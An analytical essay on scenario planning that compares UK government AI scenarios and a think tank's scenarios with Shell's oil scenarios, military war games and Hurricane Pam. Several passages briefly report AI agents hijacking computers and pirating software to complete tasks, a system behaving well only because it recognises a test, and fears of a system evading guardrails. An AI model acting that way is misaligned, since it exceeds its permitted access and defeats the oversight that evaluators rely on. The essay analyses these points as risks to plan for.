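GO-Science wrote all five scenarios "policy off", meaning that the British government introduces no new AI policy in any of them. This makes it easier to test a policy, because officials can add it to each scenario and consider what would change. Suppose they are considering requiring a licence for anyone who trains a model with a very large amount of computing power. In the Knife's Edge scenario, the rule would cover the company that matters. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, it would miss the dangerous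 developers, because their systems need much less computing power. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, people would still lose their jobs even if every company had a licence.

All five futures are fairly grim, which is a drawback. They assume that the government does nothing until 2030, which GO-Science admits is implausible. It left out any largely pleasant future because most of its experts thought good outcomes would need government action. When 32 members of the public discussed the scenarios in workshops, they found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits. GO-Science thinks this design probably contributed, although the participants were already more worried than excited before they saw the scenarios.

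### Known dangers in new combinations

The discussion paper lists dangers one at a time, so a comparison shows what the scenarios did with each.

| Danger in the discussion paper | What happens in the scenarios | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Terrorists use open-source agents to develop bioweapons | An illustration |
| Cyberattacks | Crime by AI becomes too common for the authorities to handle | Volume is a problem even when AI is only moderately capable |
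| False information | Hostile states clone voices, and schools struggle to teach pupils what a fact is | An illustration |
| Job losses | Narrow AI replaces workers while functioning as intended | A cause outside the paper's scope |
| Bias | Companies adopt AI quickly without good checks for bias | An illustration |
| Concentrated market power | One company controls a system that much of society uses | A link with dependence on AI |
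| Tests that miss dangers | A system may behave well only because it recognises a test | Little, since the 2023 annex mentions this ability |
| People handing over control | People rely on a system so heavily that pausing it is difficult | A specific need for ways to recall a model |
| AI systems seeking control | Researchers fear that a system could evade its guardrails | Little, since the story stops there |
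| AI speeding up AI research | A short "wildcard" describes an intelligence explosion | Less than the paper, which warns of having less time to prepare |

AI Disrupts the Workforce made the most useful change. The UK government had excluded powerful narrow systems from the discussion paper, which took its scope from the summit. The scenario shows that such systems could pass every technical safety test and still cause poverty and unrest. Economists had long worried about automation, so GO-Science made a known problem more specific by showing officials that their definition of frontier AI left it out.

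The Knife's Edge scenario usefully combines two dangers that the discussion paper explains separately: nobody can test a general system in every possible use, and dependence on AI makes human control hard to restore. In the scenario, the system passes the agreed tests and people build it into their work and daily lives before experts begin to doubt the tests. By then, switching it off would be very disruptive. GO-Science concludes that developers should design ways to recall and contain a model well before anyone needs them, which is more practical than a general warning about dependence.

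A minor detail in the AI Disappoints scenario comes closest to being a new risk, and the discussion paper contains nothing similar. In the scenario, the public becomes so tired of AI that companies stop calling their products AI, which makes the products harder to regulate.

The comparison is limited because the scenarios and papers drew on the same evidence and many of the same conversations with experts. An idea that appears only in a scenario may have come from an expert in a workshop before anyone wrote the scenario.

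### The missing combination

All three scenarios in which big companies control AI score 4 or 5 for safety, and both open scenarios score 1 or 2. GO-Science does not discuss this pattern, which leaves no scenario that combines tight corporate control with poor safety. The experts had not considered this combination absurd, and they thought highly capable AI would fit well with control by big companies and also with weak safety. The combination may have failed the consistency check or lost the vote.

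In GO-Science's scenario Unpredictable Advanced AI, agents pirate software and hijack other people's data and computers to complete their tasks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 behaved similarly, but they belonged to OpenAI, whose best models are closed. GO-Science had described the behaviour well but attributed it to open-source developers. This error was important because an official who relied on the scenario would have watched the open-source community.

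GO-Science recognized that closed systems could be dangerous. In the Knife's Edge scenario, experts fear that the company's system could start its own training runs. But they become alarmed only after the company has launched it as a service, whereas OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test. None of the five scenarios centers on an accident inside a company before release, the problem that METR and *AI 2027* raised in 2025. GO-Science missed this problem, which arose within the years its scenarios covered.

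No scenario scores high on international cooperation. The highest score is 3, in the scenario where AI matters least. Yet GO-Science calls cooperation a "low regret" policy, one worth having whatever happens, because more of it would make every scenario easier to manage. That may well be true, but without a highly cooperative scenario, the set can't show what cooperation would achieve or what its downsides would be.

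### Fifteen turning points

GO-Science lists 15 turning points in 2025 that lead to its five futures. They could not all have happened, since one scenario needs a breakthrough that year and another needs a crash. It would therefore be unfair to judge the scenarios by how many of the turning points happened, but those that happened show which future the world seemed to be approaching.

The Wild West scenario contains the best of these turning points. GO-Science expected AI products from authoritarian states to go on sale worldwide in 2025, and expected some British users to welcome their low prices and high quality while others stayed wary. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model that January and drew a similar reaction. GO-Science deserves less credit for expecting criminals to start selling phishing tools based on open models, because one such tool, WormGPT, was already on sale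 in the summer of 2023.

AI Disappoints was the least accurate scenario. In it, investors abandon AI in 2025 and cause a brief financial crisis, but the Government Office for Science itself reported in 2026 that investment in AI had grown a great deal since 2023.

*AI Disrupts the Workforce* was right that data centres would be in short supply, but wrong that the shortage would push companies towards narrow systems. General models now do many of the tasks that GO-Science assigned to narrow ones.

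Of GO-Science's five scenarios, Knife's Edge looks most like late 2026, when many people use very capable closed models and testers aren't sure what their tests prove. The events leading up to this were somewhat different in the scenario. There, a new architecture renews progress in 2025, whereas companies actually got much of their progress from training models to reason for longer before answering. The scenario also includes a medical breakthrough that wins over the public, which did not happen.

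GO-Science's largest misjudgement may concern AI that improves AI. Its first set of scenarios listed an intelligence explosion among ten wildcards, events it considered possible but unlikely by 2030. Later official work treats very fast progress more seriously. The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes paths to 2030 in which progress slows, continues at its current rate, or accelerates sharply because AI speeds up AI research. The UK's new scenarios range from one with slower progress and less disruption than expected to one in which AI progress takes off, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026).

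A range like the one in the Safety Report is easier to defend than a detailed scenario because it contains fewer claims, but it is less useful for finding problems. An official who reads "progress accelerates" doesn't learn which company has the fastest system or whether anyone outside that company knows about it.

### Evidence of use

In its 2026 update, the Government Office for Science reports that people have used the first set of scenarios "across government to stress test policies". The office does not name any department, or any policy that changed as a result. The claim is also the office's account of its own work, so it is weak evidence of influence.

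The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* credits reports by GO-Science and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology with laying the groundwork for an international agreement on evaluating the science of AI safety. But it credits the reports as a group, and the scenarios may have contributed little to the agreement.

The government did think the exercise was worth repeating. GO-Science produced the update with the same department and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and so knows much more about them than most officials did in 2023. A short published account of one stress test, showing the policy before and after the test, would be better evidence than either official statement.

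### A think tank's version

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used a similar method for *The future of AI*, which it finished in April 2025. It began with 25 factors, kept nine, and turned each of those into a yes-or-no question, which gave 512 possible sets of answers. CFG discarded the sets it found implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest, and wrote five scenarios with two endings each.

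It also explained many of its choices, so readers can disagree with them. For instance, it ruled out futures with an arms race between the United States and China but no AI that greatly speeds up AI research, on the grounds that governments would not otherwise treat AI as such an urgent security matter. This rule removes 128 of the 512 futures. It is open to doubt, since a government might start racing for fear that its rival will automate research first.

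The Centre for Future Generations also left out futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the set small, not because it considered these futures unlikely. This is reasonable if the aim is to prepare for trouble, but it means readers shouldn't treat the amount of misuse in the scenarios as a forecast.

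CFG lists Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* among its influences, and says the story gave early hints about which factors to follow, such as the supply of computing power and competition between organisations. So a detailed scenario helped in building a scenario set, which is a modest and easily overlooked use.

The think tank's stories also have characters. One ending of its "Plateau" scenario features an invented American company, OmniAI, known for giving its models away. Its new model turns out to be good at finding software flaws. OmniAI's leaders fear misuse, but the company's identity depends on openness, and its staff argue about what to do. They release the model with protections against harmful retraining, but hold back the software that would make it a reliable agent.

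Volunteers soon build that software themselves. European governments decline to restrict open models, because these let public services use AI without sending sensitive data elsewhere. In December 2027 a research group breaks the model's protections, and hackers start using it. Small businesses then have to buy defences from AI companies, some of which profit from a danger their industry created. The major powers often ignore attacks on rival countries.

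Unpredictable Advanced AI describes nearly the same danger, but GO-Science attributes it to "a group of open source developers". Some of them left big companies because they worried that a few firms held too much power, but nobody in the story weighs that worry against the risk of misuse or argues about whether to release the agents. An official could learn from either story that open agents could be dangerous, but only the one about OmniAI shows who would oppose a restriction and why.

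### What a government can't easily publish

GO-Science presents many of the hardest conflicts as questions. For example, the Knife's Edge chapter includes the question "A huge amount of power sits with private companies – how do governments respond?" Anyone writing this as a story would have to describe the response, which might embarrass the government. Britain wants AI companies to invest there and also has to decide how strictly to regulate them. This conflict never arises in the scenarios because they are "policy off", meaning they assume no new government policy.

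*AI 2027* describes a weakness in British oversight more specifically than the UK government's own Knife's Edge scenario does. In *AI 2027*, a loophole lets OpenBrain keep Agent-2 from the UK's AI Security Institute. In Knife's Edge, the company's system clears "the agreed checks", but the scenario does not specify who agreed to them or whether they cover what happens inside the company.

Officials have good reasons to be careful, though. If a government published a dated story in which a named company lost control of its AI, investors might sell the company's shares despite a disclaimer. Other governments might read a story about an invasion of Taiwan as a sign of what British intelligence expects. Britain had also invited China to the Bletchley Park summit, where both countries signed the declaration. A British story about Chinese spies stealing American models, published the week before,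 could have made that agreement harder to reach.

Departments might also give a single, detailed official story too much authority and all prepare for the same future. With five scenarios, they are at least reminded that any one of them may not happen. Vague wording also stays accurate for longer. GO-Science was right about cheap AI from an authoritarian state without having to guess DeepSeek's name.

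Most of these reasons concern publication, so officials could still choose one of the public scenarios, add real companies and dates, and work through it in private. Someone should play the British government, including the minister who has just announced the company's new data centre.

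## Corporate scenario planning

The scenario sets that governments now write about AI follow a method that the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell made famous. In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab countries cut oil production and stopped selling to some of Israel's supporters. By January the official price of Gulf crude had roughly quadrupled. Shell's planners had been warning managers about a supply disruption for a year, and business writers still cite the case as proof that scenarios work.

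The best-known account is *Scenarios* (1985), by Pierre Wack, the economist who led the work. He is more modest about the work than many people who retell the story.

### A warning older than the scenarios

By Wack's account, Shell knew about the main problem before it wrote any scenarios. Its planning system looked only six years ahead, a short time for an oil project, so the company commissioned studies of the year 2000 and then had a dozen of its largest businesses look 15 years ahead. They concluded that spare production capacity would soon run out, that the world would depend on the Persian Gulf for extra oil, and that Gulf governments would limit production to make their reserves last. The market had long favored buyers and would soon favor sellers. Shell turned to scenarios in 1971 because these findings made its ordinary forecasts look unreliable.

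The first four scenarios did little good because managers didn't know what to do with them. One assumed no surprises, and the others featured much higher taxes in oil-producing countries, slow economic growth, or a shift to coal and nuclear power. Wack decided that combining obvious uncertainties leads only to obvious conclusions. That is a reasonable worry about any scenarios built the way GO-Science built its own.

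His team then studied what each oil-producing country wanted. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves but expected to earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had little reason to pump faster. Iran could spend the money, but its reserves would soon start to shrink, so it would prefer higher prices to higher output. No country had both plenty of oil and a strong reason to sell it quickly. This exercise was much like the AI Futures Project's equilibrium test.

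In September 1972, the planners presented six new scenarios. Three had a supply disruption in 1975, when the oil companies' price agreement with producers was due for renegotiation. The other three assumed, as most managers did, that there would somehow be enough oil, and described what this would require. In the one Wack called "three miracles", explorers found huge reserves everywhere at once, producers sold as much as customers wanted, and no war, accident or boom ever created a need for spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil region a 30% chance of having enough. If there were three regions and their chances were independent, all three would have enough with a probability of 0.3^3, or under 3%, which the planners used to challenge the managers' assumption.

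Other people also expected trouble in the oil market. According to *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on Shell's scenario archives, OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, argued in 1967 that oil was a limited resource and should cost more as it ran down. President Nixon acknowledged a coming fuel shortage in 1972. In February that year, seven months before Wack's presentation, the Saudi oil minister said publicly that oil left in the ground was a better investment than money in the bank. The head of Shell also told the British prime minister in 1971 that Middle Eastern reserves were declining. This may not be independent evidence, because Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, recalls that Shell's chairman discussed the early scenario work with the prime minister late that year.

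The scenarios therefore made a known danger more specific, mainly by explaining why each producer would hold back oil. They correctly predicted that supply would be disrupted, but they got the date wrong and expected the cause to be a negotiation, not a war. They also underestimated the price. Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, reports that the highest price in the scenario book of January 1973 was $6.15 a barrel. A year later the official price was above $11. Jefferson says he had earlier given Shell's chairman a personal guess of $10 to $12. He is recalling this after fifty years, and it reflects well on him, but if it is accurate, one well-informed person predicted the price better without a scenario.

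### How much did Shell act on them?

Wack's presentation persuaded top management to extend scenario planning and to warn the governments of the main oil-consuming countries. His team concluded from meetings with these governments that they would react only after the event. Shell's next rank of managers seemed to enjoy the scenarios, but no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres acted on them in the following months.

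Wack now decided that his job was to change how managers saw their business, rather than to describe the future accurately, as he had thought before. In 1973 his team dropped the scenarios in which there was enough oil and treated the disruption as certain. It added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or 15 years late, so that managers could see how much they would regret preparing too early. It also told each part of the company what to expect. Managers who produced oil would lose most of their concessions, and those who refined and sold it would be working in a slow-growing industry.

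This went much better, but Wack adds that if anyone still had doubts, "the events of October soon made them believers", so some of the persuasion came from the crisis itself. In its anniversary book, Shell (2013) claims that its decision makers were "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it", which is hard to reconcile with Wack's figure of one-third.

It is also uncertain when the planners first compared the coming crisis to river rapids. Wack says his team did so in its 1973 scenarios, whereas Jefferson finds "the Rapids" introduced in a scenario book from October 1974, a year after the embargo. Jefferson does confirm that the planners issued a paper in May 1973, before the war, urging governments to prepare for an oil crisis, though its writers called their assumption extreme.

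It is unclear whether the scenarios helped Shell prosper. Wack says that they gave its businesses around the world a shared picture of the crisis, so that each could respond in its own way. But he also says that Shell was already less centralised than its competitors, and this alone could have helped it adapt. The two explanations can't be separated because there was no similarly decentralised oil company without scenarios to compare it with. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, add that the method became established at Shell only after training and a redesign of the company's whole planning system, changes that might have improved its decisions even without scenarios.

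Shell made some bad decisions based on the scenarios. The planners had considered that expensive oil would encourage nuclear power, and in 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, a company with a new type of reactor. Shell later concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably, and it sold its share in 1981. The head of planning recalled that his team's work had led directly to Shell's investments in coal and nuclear power. Anyone who credits the scenarios with Shell's success in the oil crisis should also count the reactor investment against them.

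Shell's planners missed a larger problem, the environmental effects of burning fossil fuels. *Ghost in a Shell* finds almost no mention of these effects in the archives, and concludes that the scenarios did not deal with carbon dioxide until the late 1980s. Jefferson dates the company's first study of the greenhouse effect to April 1986. Scientists had warned the American president about carbon dioxide in 1965, and Shell's planners had been studying the year 2000 since the late 1960s, so the problem was already known and fell within the period they were studying.

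*Ghost in a Shell* suggests that the scenarios were also meant to counter the argument, made by both OPEC and environmentalists, that the world would have to live with limited resources. Shell could use stories about innovation to present a future without those limits. The company also shared its early scenarios with British and American policymakers to alert them to the threat from OPEC, which was also a threat to Shell's profits. That doesn't make the warning wrong, but it means Shell had a reason to warn governments even if the threat wasn't neglected. AI scenarios face a similar complaint, that they advance their authors' goals.

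### Asking transport experts about real investments

One way to study the effect of scenarios is to ask people to judge a decision before and after a scenario exercise, since a company can't go through the same crisis both with and without them. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, did this in three workshops on American freight transport. A state transport department, an ocean port and a federal agency each hosted one to help with its own plans for the next 30 years.

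The participants included chief executives of haulage companies, transport managers at large businesses and government planners. The hosts chose them for their knowledge and told them that their opinions would inform real plans. They considered 16 possible investments, such as roads, railway lines and ports, at the state department and 15 at the port. For each one, they said whether the agency should make the investment and how confident they were.

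They answered these questions before seeing any scenario. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of three or four scenarios, balancing the groups by type of employer. Participants read their scenario in advance, watched a video about it and discussed what it would mean for transport. They then voted on the investments with poker chips, dividing 100 points among the useful ones and vetoing up to three wasteful ones. After voting, they answered the original questions again. The groups then presented their scenarios and votes to one another, and everyone answered the questions a third time.

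Looking at several scenarios did not make people more or less confident overall. At the port, 198 of 285 judgements (69%) changed between the first and third questionnaires, but average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4%. At the state department, 189 of 343 judgements (55%) changed, again with no clear overall shift in confidence. Some people became more confident and others less, and the changes roughly cancelled out.

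The direction of the changes varied with the scenario. After the port's participants had worked through a single scenario, 288 of 404 judgements had changed, and 47% of these changes favoured the investment. That share was 63% (39 of 62) for investments the group had voted useful in its scenario and 31% (22 of 70) for those it had voted wasteful. This is limited evidence that scenarios guide judgement, because the same people cast the votes and filled in the questionnaire soon afterwards. Someone who had just called a railway line useful in front of colleagues might have endorsed it on paper partly to be consistent.

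Participants who were already certain changed their judgements least often. At the port, 37% of judgements made with complete certainty changed after one scenario, compared with 71% of all judgements. The pattern at the state department was similar. This may be partly an artefact, because someone who is completely certain that an investment is good can't become more favourable towards it. But it is still discouraging, because Wack most wanted to reach managers who were sure that the old conditions would last.

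The federal workshop tested whether scenarios make people prefer flexible plans. Its 27 participants chose among four strategies for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, making 351 choices in all. The least flexible strategy was to build specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside for that kind of infrastructure and decide later how to spend it.

| Strategy | Before the scenarios | After several scenarios |
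|---|---|---|
| 1 (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| 2 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 12% | 23% |
| 4 (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

Support for the least flexible strategy fell by 15 percentage points, and strategy 3 gained most of that support. This is probably the most useful result for a planner, since scenario sets are supposed to encourage flexibility. Half of the choices were still for the least flexible strategy, perhaps because much American infrastructure was in such poor condition that participants wanted to start building.

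None of the workshops had a control group, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice. A day of discussion with other experts might have changed as many minds without any scenarios. Participants could also have guessed the answer the researchers hoped for, because the questionnaire pointed out which strategies were more flexible. The statistical tests treated the 351 choices as independent, although each participant made 13 of them, so the results look more certain than they are. Phadnis and colleagues acknowledge the missing control group and note that their participants were not accountable for the results and used the scenarios only once.

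### Fifty-two studies and little proof

Phadnis and colleagues found only three earlier experiments on how scenario planning affects managers' judgement, all with students. In one, business students gave wider ranges for quantities such as market share after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident. In another, psychology students became more confident in their forecasts of things like Chicago's murder rate. In the third, scenarios made people less sensitive to how a choice was worded, and participants rated their own decisions more highly. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's experiments are another reason for caution, because working through scenarios led people to assign too much probability to too many outcomes.

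The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) reviews 52 studies that tried to evaluate scenarios. It finds "little compelling evidence" for many of the large claims people make about scenarios. RAND researchers wrote the review, and RAND helped invent the method, so they had no obvious reason to be harsh.

A review of scenario planning found just one study, of UK water companies and information technology consultancies, that compared the business performance of organisations that used scenarios with that of organisations that didn't. The review's main text says that scenario use was associated with higher profits in both industries, but its annotated bibliography describes the results for water companies as mixed. Even a clear correlation would not show that scenarios raise profits, because a profitable company can more easily afford a planning department.

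Scenarios can also backfire, according to the review, because managers may reject one that threatens them with something they can do nothing about. In one failed exercise, the stories focused on futures in which the company's strategy would fail but offered no alternative. Researchers who studied the exercise think this can make managers cling to the strategy even more. That supports the AI Futures Project's decision to follow *AI 2027* with a plan.

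Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) introduce a special issue of the California Management Review in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*. They write of the method's "proven advantages" but admit that it is hard to define and measure and has no standard criteria for a good scenario. All six are scenario-planning scholars, including Phadnis. They cite the freight workshops to support their claim that scenarios help leaders develop more flexible strategies, so that claim rests largely on evidence with no control group.

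The evidence is thin partly because "scenario planning" covers many different activities. At a Dutch planning institute, members of a single team had three conflicting ideas of what their scenario diagram meant. The special issue includes a study of 24 large Australian companies that wrote climate scenarios for disclosure purposes. The scenarios' assumptions varied so widely that investors could hardly compare them, and only some companies showed that the scenarios had changed a decision. An average effect across such different activities would not mean much. Control groups are also rare, because an organisation that pays for an exercise usually wants all its senior people to take part.

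Successes also get reported more often than failures. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes a credit union that depended on the energy company Enron. Its managers considered scenarios in which Enron could no longer support its growth, and they reduced this dependence before Enron collapsed in 2001. Organizations that prepare for a misfortune that never happens rarely get written about. By 1981, 38% of the 1,000 largest American companies reported using scenarios. If each of these 380 companies had prepared for one misfortune with a 5% chance of happening, about 19 would have looked prescient by luck.

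### Looking for problems nobody had listed

Most research on scenario planning measures whether scenarios change people's decisions or whether participants think the exercise helped them. The European Environment Agency's review includes one study in which participants rated their conversation skills higher after a scenario project, and another in which managers at a Californian water agency reported understanding climate change better. Participants could gain both benefits without learning of any new danger.

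The freight workshops couldn't have detected a new danger either. The hosts chose the investments in advance, and every questionnaire asked about the same ones. If a participant had realised that a port depended on a single vulnerable bridge, the questionnaire would have recorded this only if it changed her opinion of a listed investment. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that future studies record the reasons people give for their choices. That would come closer to measuring discovery, because a reason might refer to a problem nobody had mentioned.

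Two studies in the European review come closest to testing whether scenarios go beyond familiar worries. In one, researchers working for an American national security commission in 1999 examined 20 scenario studies, more than half of which used Shell's method or a variation of it. All 20 tended to extend current concerns and rarely considered anything startling. The commission itself, however, warned of large terrorist attacks on the United States two years before those of September 2001.

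The other study looked for sudden breaks with the past in 22 sets of scenarios and found none in half of them. Ten of the 11 sets with such breaks came from informal discussion and intuition, and none came from a computer model. Another paper in the review suggests that scenarios miss these breaks because planners who combine a few key uncertainties usually throw out combinations that seem contradictory, and a real surprise often looks contradictory beforehand. GO-Science's missing combination may be an example.

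These counts are evidence that scenario sets often fail to find anything unexpected, but they are weaker evidence of the method's successes, because a story can contain a dramatic break that is neither new nor likely. A better test would start with a group of experts and a list of every risk their organisation already knew about. Half the experts, chosen at random, would write scenarios, while the other half spent the same time listing risks in any way they liked. Judges who didn't know which half had suggested a risk would then decide whether it was new and worth investigating. If the scenario writers found five such risks and the others found four, writing scenarios would hardly have been worth the effort.

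### Readiness instead of prediction

Practitioners often reply that researchers are judging scenarios by the wrong standard. Schwartz (1992), in *Re‐perceiving the future through the lens of the past*, says that a main purpose of good scenario planning is to train people to recognise signs of a surprise and act on them. A history of Shell's scenarios in Harvard Business Review (2013) likewise says that they have "never really been about predicting the future". On this view, it hardly matters that the oil crisis came earlier than 1975, when Wack's team expected it, because a manager who had already thought about such a crisis would know what to do.

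This is a fair defence of wrong dates. But its supporters also mention that Shell foresaw the crisis, and they can't count accurate predictions as successes if they dismiss inaccurate ones as irrelevant. Wack also wanted scenarios to do more than prepare people. Rohrbeck Heger's *Using Scenarios as a Strategic Tool* (2019) quotes him as saying that scenarios should help people understand risk and discover options they were unaware of, and that discovering options matters more in the long run.

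Researchers could also measure readiness, for example by comparing how soon managers with and without scenario training respond to the same early warning. A case in the special issue shows why the comparison is necessary. In 2005 the new director of NASA's Johnson Space Center, which trains astronauts and runs their missions, asked for a 20-year strategy. A team from outside the centre's leadership wrote three scenarios, including one in which the centre would connect NASA with private companies and other countries. Many leaders thought private human spaceflight was unrealistic, and in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own. Yet over the following years the centre adopted much of the idea, formed partnerships with industry, and began using the scenario team's vocabulary.

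One of the two researchers who describe this case had worked at NASA for more than three decades, so he could notice changes in attitude that an outsider would miss, but he couldn't know what would have happened without the scenarios. By 2020, when SpaceX carried its first NASA astronauts, the centre would have had to work with private companies even if no one had written the scenarios.

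## Military and emergency exercises

Armed forces and emergency services also rehearse for events that may never happen. When one does happen, people can compare it with the rehearsal in some detail, which is rarely possible with a company's scenarios.

### The Naval War College and the war with Japan

Between the world wars, students at the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, repeatedly played out a war with Japan. In 1960 Admiral Chester Nimitz, a graduate who had commanded the Pacific Fleet, told the college that so many people had played this war in so many ways that "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise" (quoted in a Hoover Institution essay). The blog Navy Matters (2013) quotes the rest of the remark, which makes one exception for the kamikaze attacks near the end of the war.

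The early games replayed historical battles or matched the Americans against the British. Later ones followed War Plan Orange, the Navy's plan for defeating Japan. The rules included the best available estimates of what each side's ships and weapons could do, and the faculty encouraged students to question them. Many students first thought seriously about aircraft or submarines during these games.

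Playing so often made rare events much easier to find. If something happens in 5% of games, four games have a 19% chance of including it at least once, and 100 games have a 99% chance. But repetition doesn't help with anything the rules exclude. American officers learned only well into the war that Japan's best torpedo had a far longer range than they had believed, so every game based on the Navy's estimates would have contained the same error.

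Nimitz's remark is also weaker evidence than it sounds. He was speaking to the college itself, 15 years after the war. Once people have played a war in hundreds of ways, almost any real event will resemble one of the games, but an officer in 1935 couldn't have known which one to prepare for. The attack on Pearl Harbor surprised the fleet, even though a surprise attack by Japan was a familiar idea.

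The Hoover Institution calls it a myth that the college won the war in the Pacific simply by doing its job well. The games refined a plan that already existed, and the Navy's staff often ignored them. The games mattered more because the students later became the officers who planned the campaigns, and because the college pressed for aircraft carriers and amphibious forces.

### How Red sank the fleet

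In the summer of 2002 the US military held Millennium Challenge, a three-week war game that Congress had ordered. It cost $250 million and involved more than 13,500 people. According to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the aim was to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning wars quickly. The game was set in 2007. A Blue team of 350 played the United States, and a Red team of 90, commanded by the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, played a Gulf country resembling Iraq or Iran. General Buck Kernan, who ran Joint Forces Command, said publicly beforehand that Red could win (Zenko, *Millennium Challenge*, 2015).

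Van Riper expected Blue to intercept his communications, so he sent sensitive orders by courier and had control towers signal to aircraft with lights. After Blue sent an ultimatum demanding surrender, he decided to strike first. He attacked with speedboats full of explosives and with missiles fired from the shore, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft. Within about ten minutes he had sunk 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier.

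The referees, who answered to Kernan, put most of the fleet back. According to Van Riper's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the government kept secret until 2024, they ruled that he had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship. He wrote that they reached this result by working out how many ships Blue needed to continue.

Kernan gave his account at a press briefing, the Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Real troops were waiting to practise a landing, and he had their transport planes for only 36 hours. The attack had also been easier than it should have been. The real ships in the exercise had to stay in training lanes near the coast, and the software moved the simulated fleet to match, which put Blue's ships just offshore instead of beyond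 the horizon. The organisers had also switched off some of the ships' defences because they kept firing at commercial traffic in the simulation.

The 19 sinkings are therefore a poor estimate of what would happen in a real battle, and restarting the game was reasonable. Blue learned from the defeat and fought off later attacks. The organisers' next decisions are harder to defend. They made Red expose its air defences so that Blue could destroy them, and they forbade it to fire on troop planes or use chemical weapons. When Blue couldn't gather enough force to take four islands, they had Red surrender two of them. When Blue couldn't find Red's general, they scripted his location each day until Blue killed him at the scheduled time. Van Riper had given up command after six days. In a passage Zenko quotes, the official report states that "the end state was scripted".

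A scripted game can still test some things. Kernan wanted to know whether commanders could plan a raid quickly and communicate while doing it, and he told reporters that two of his four main concepts weren't ready. But such a game can't show that Blue would beat an enemy who was trying to win. Van Riper's report warns against drawing any conclusion from Blue's success at shooting down ballistic missiles, because Blue fired 67 more interceptors of one type than would have existed even if the first 50 had arrived a year early.

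The report also describes a failure unrelated to the software. Before the attack, an intelligence assessment had noted signs that Red was training to hit a valuable ship with several weapons almost simultaneously. The day before, Red flew a rehearsal with about two-thirds of the aircraft it planned to use, and Blue didn't react. This failure is probably the more useful finding, because moving the ships further out to sea would not have fixed it.

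The danger was already known, because in October 2000 suicide bombers in a small boat had badly damaged an American destroyer, the USS Cole. The game also showed that many cheap weapons arriving together could overwhelm a fleet's defences. Jones, in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, thinks it foreshadowed the difficulties of invading Iraq in 2003. That overstates the link, because the worst of those difficulties came on land and after the invasion. Blue's commander, B. B. Bell, most clearly applied the lesson. He estimates that he later set up at least 20 "red teams", groups that look for weaknesses by acting as the enemy.

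### Conditions for a surprise

The two American games suggest that an exercise can surprise its organisers more easily when it is cheap enough to repeat. The War College played cheap games many times, whereas Joint Forces Command had one expensive chance, with troops waiting. Kernan concluded that he would rather test concepts mostly in simulation, where a team can stop, reset and try again. Red's victory could then have stood as the result of the first run, and the troops could have carried out the landing as separate training.

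The opponent also needs freedom to act. Zenko traces part of the trouble to unclear lines of authority. Van Riper's chief of staff was receiving orders from the referees, so Red was being directed by two people or groups with different aims. But a free opponent may still be biased. Van Riper already thought the new concepts were dangerous and set out to win in order to expose them.

Independent referees are probably the hardest condition to meet, because whoever pays for a game usually wants something from it. Joint Forces Command was developing the concepts, running the game and reporting the results. In its exercise the year before, the referees told Van Riper that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue never knew where they were. The command then told Congress that the exercise had supported its ideas. The War College's faculty were more independent of the Navy's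 leaders, but they also wrote the rules of their own games, as did the facilitators of Intelligence Rising.

All this advice comes from comparing a few cases. A fair test would be to run the same game several times, sometimes with referees from inside the sponsoring organisation and sometimes with referees from outside it, and count how often each group let the sponsor's side lose.

### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

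In July 2004 more than 300 officials met in Louisiana to plan for Hurricane Pam, an invented storm that floods New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. The danger was so familiar that planners already called it the "New Orleans Scenario". According to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's report on Katrina, Louisiana asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to fund a plan in August 2000, after a near miss in 1998. The money for the exercise arrived in 2004 and had to be spent by that September. Officials normally write a plan and then test it, but they had so little time that they held the exercise first and based the plan on it.

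Madhu Beriwal, whose company IEM ran the exercise, later compared the two storms for the Senate. Most of the figures below come from Beriwal (2006), in *Preparing for a Catastrophe*. Katrina's death toll comes from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Hurricane Katrina* (2006).

| | Pam (projected) | Katrina (actual) |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 20 inches | 18 inches |
| Flooding in New Orleans | 10–20 feet | Up to 20 feet in some areas |
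| Levees | Water flows over them | They break |
| People in public shelters before landfall | 55,000 | About 60,000 |
| Louisiana customers or residents without power | 786,359 | 881,400 |
| Hospitals | 15% affected across 13 parishes | All affected in New Orleans |
| Residents who left before landfall | 36% | 80–90% |
| Deaths | 61,290 | More than 1,500 |

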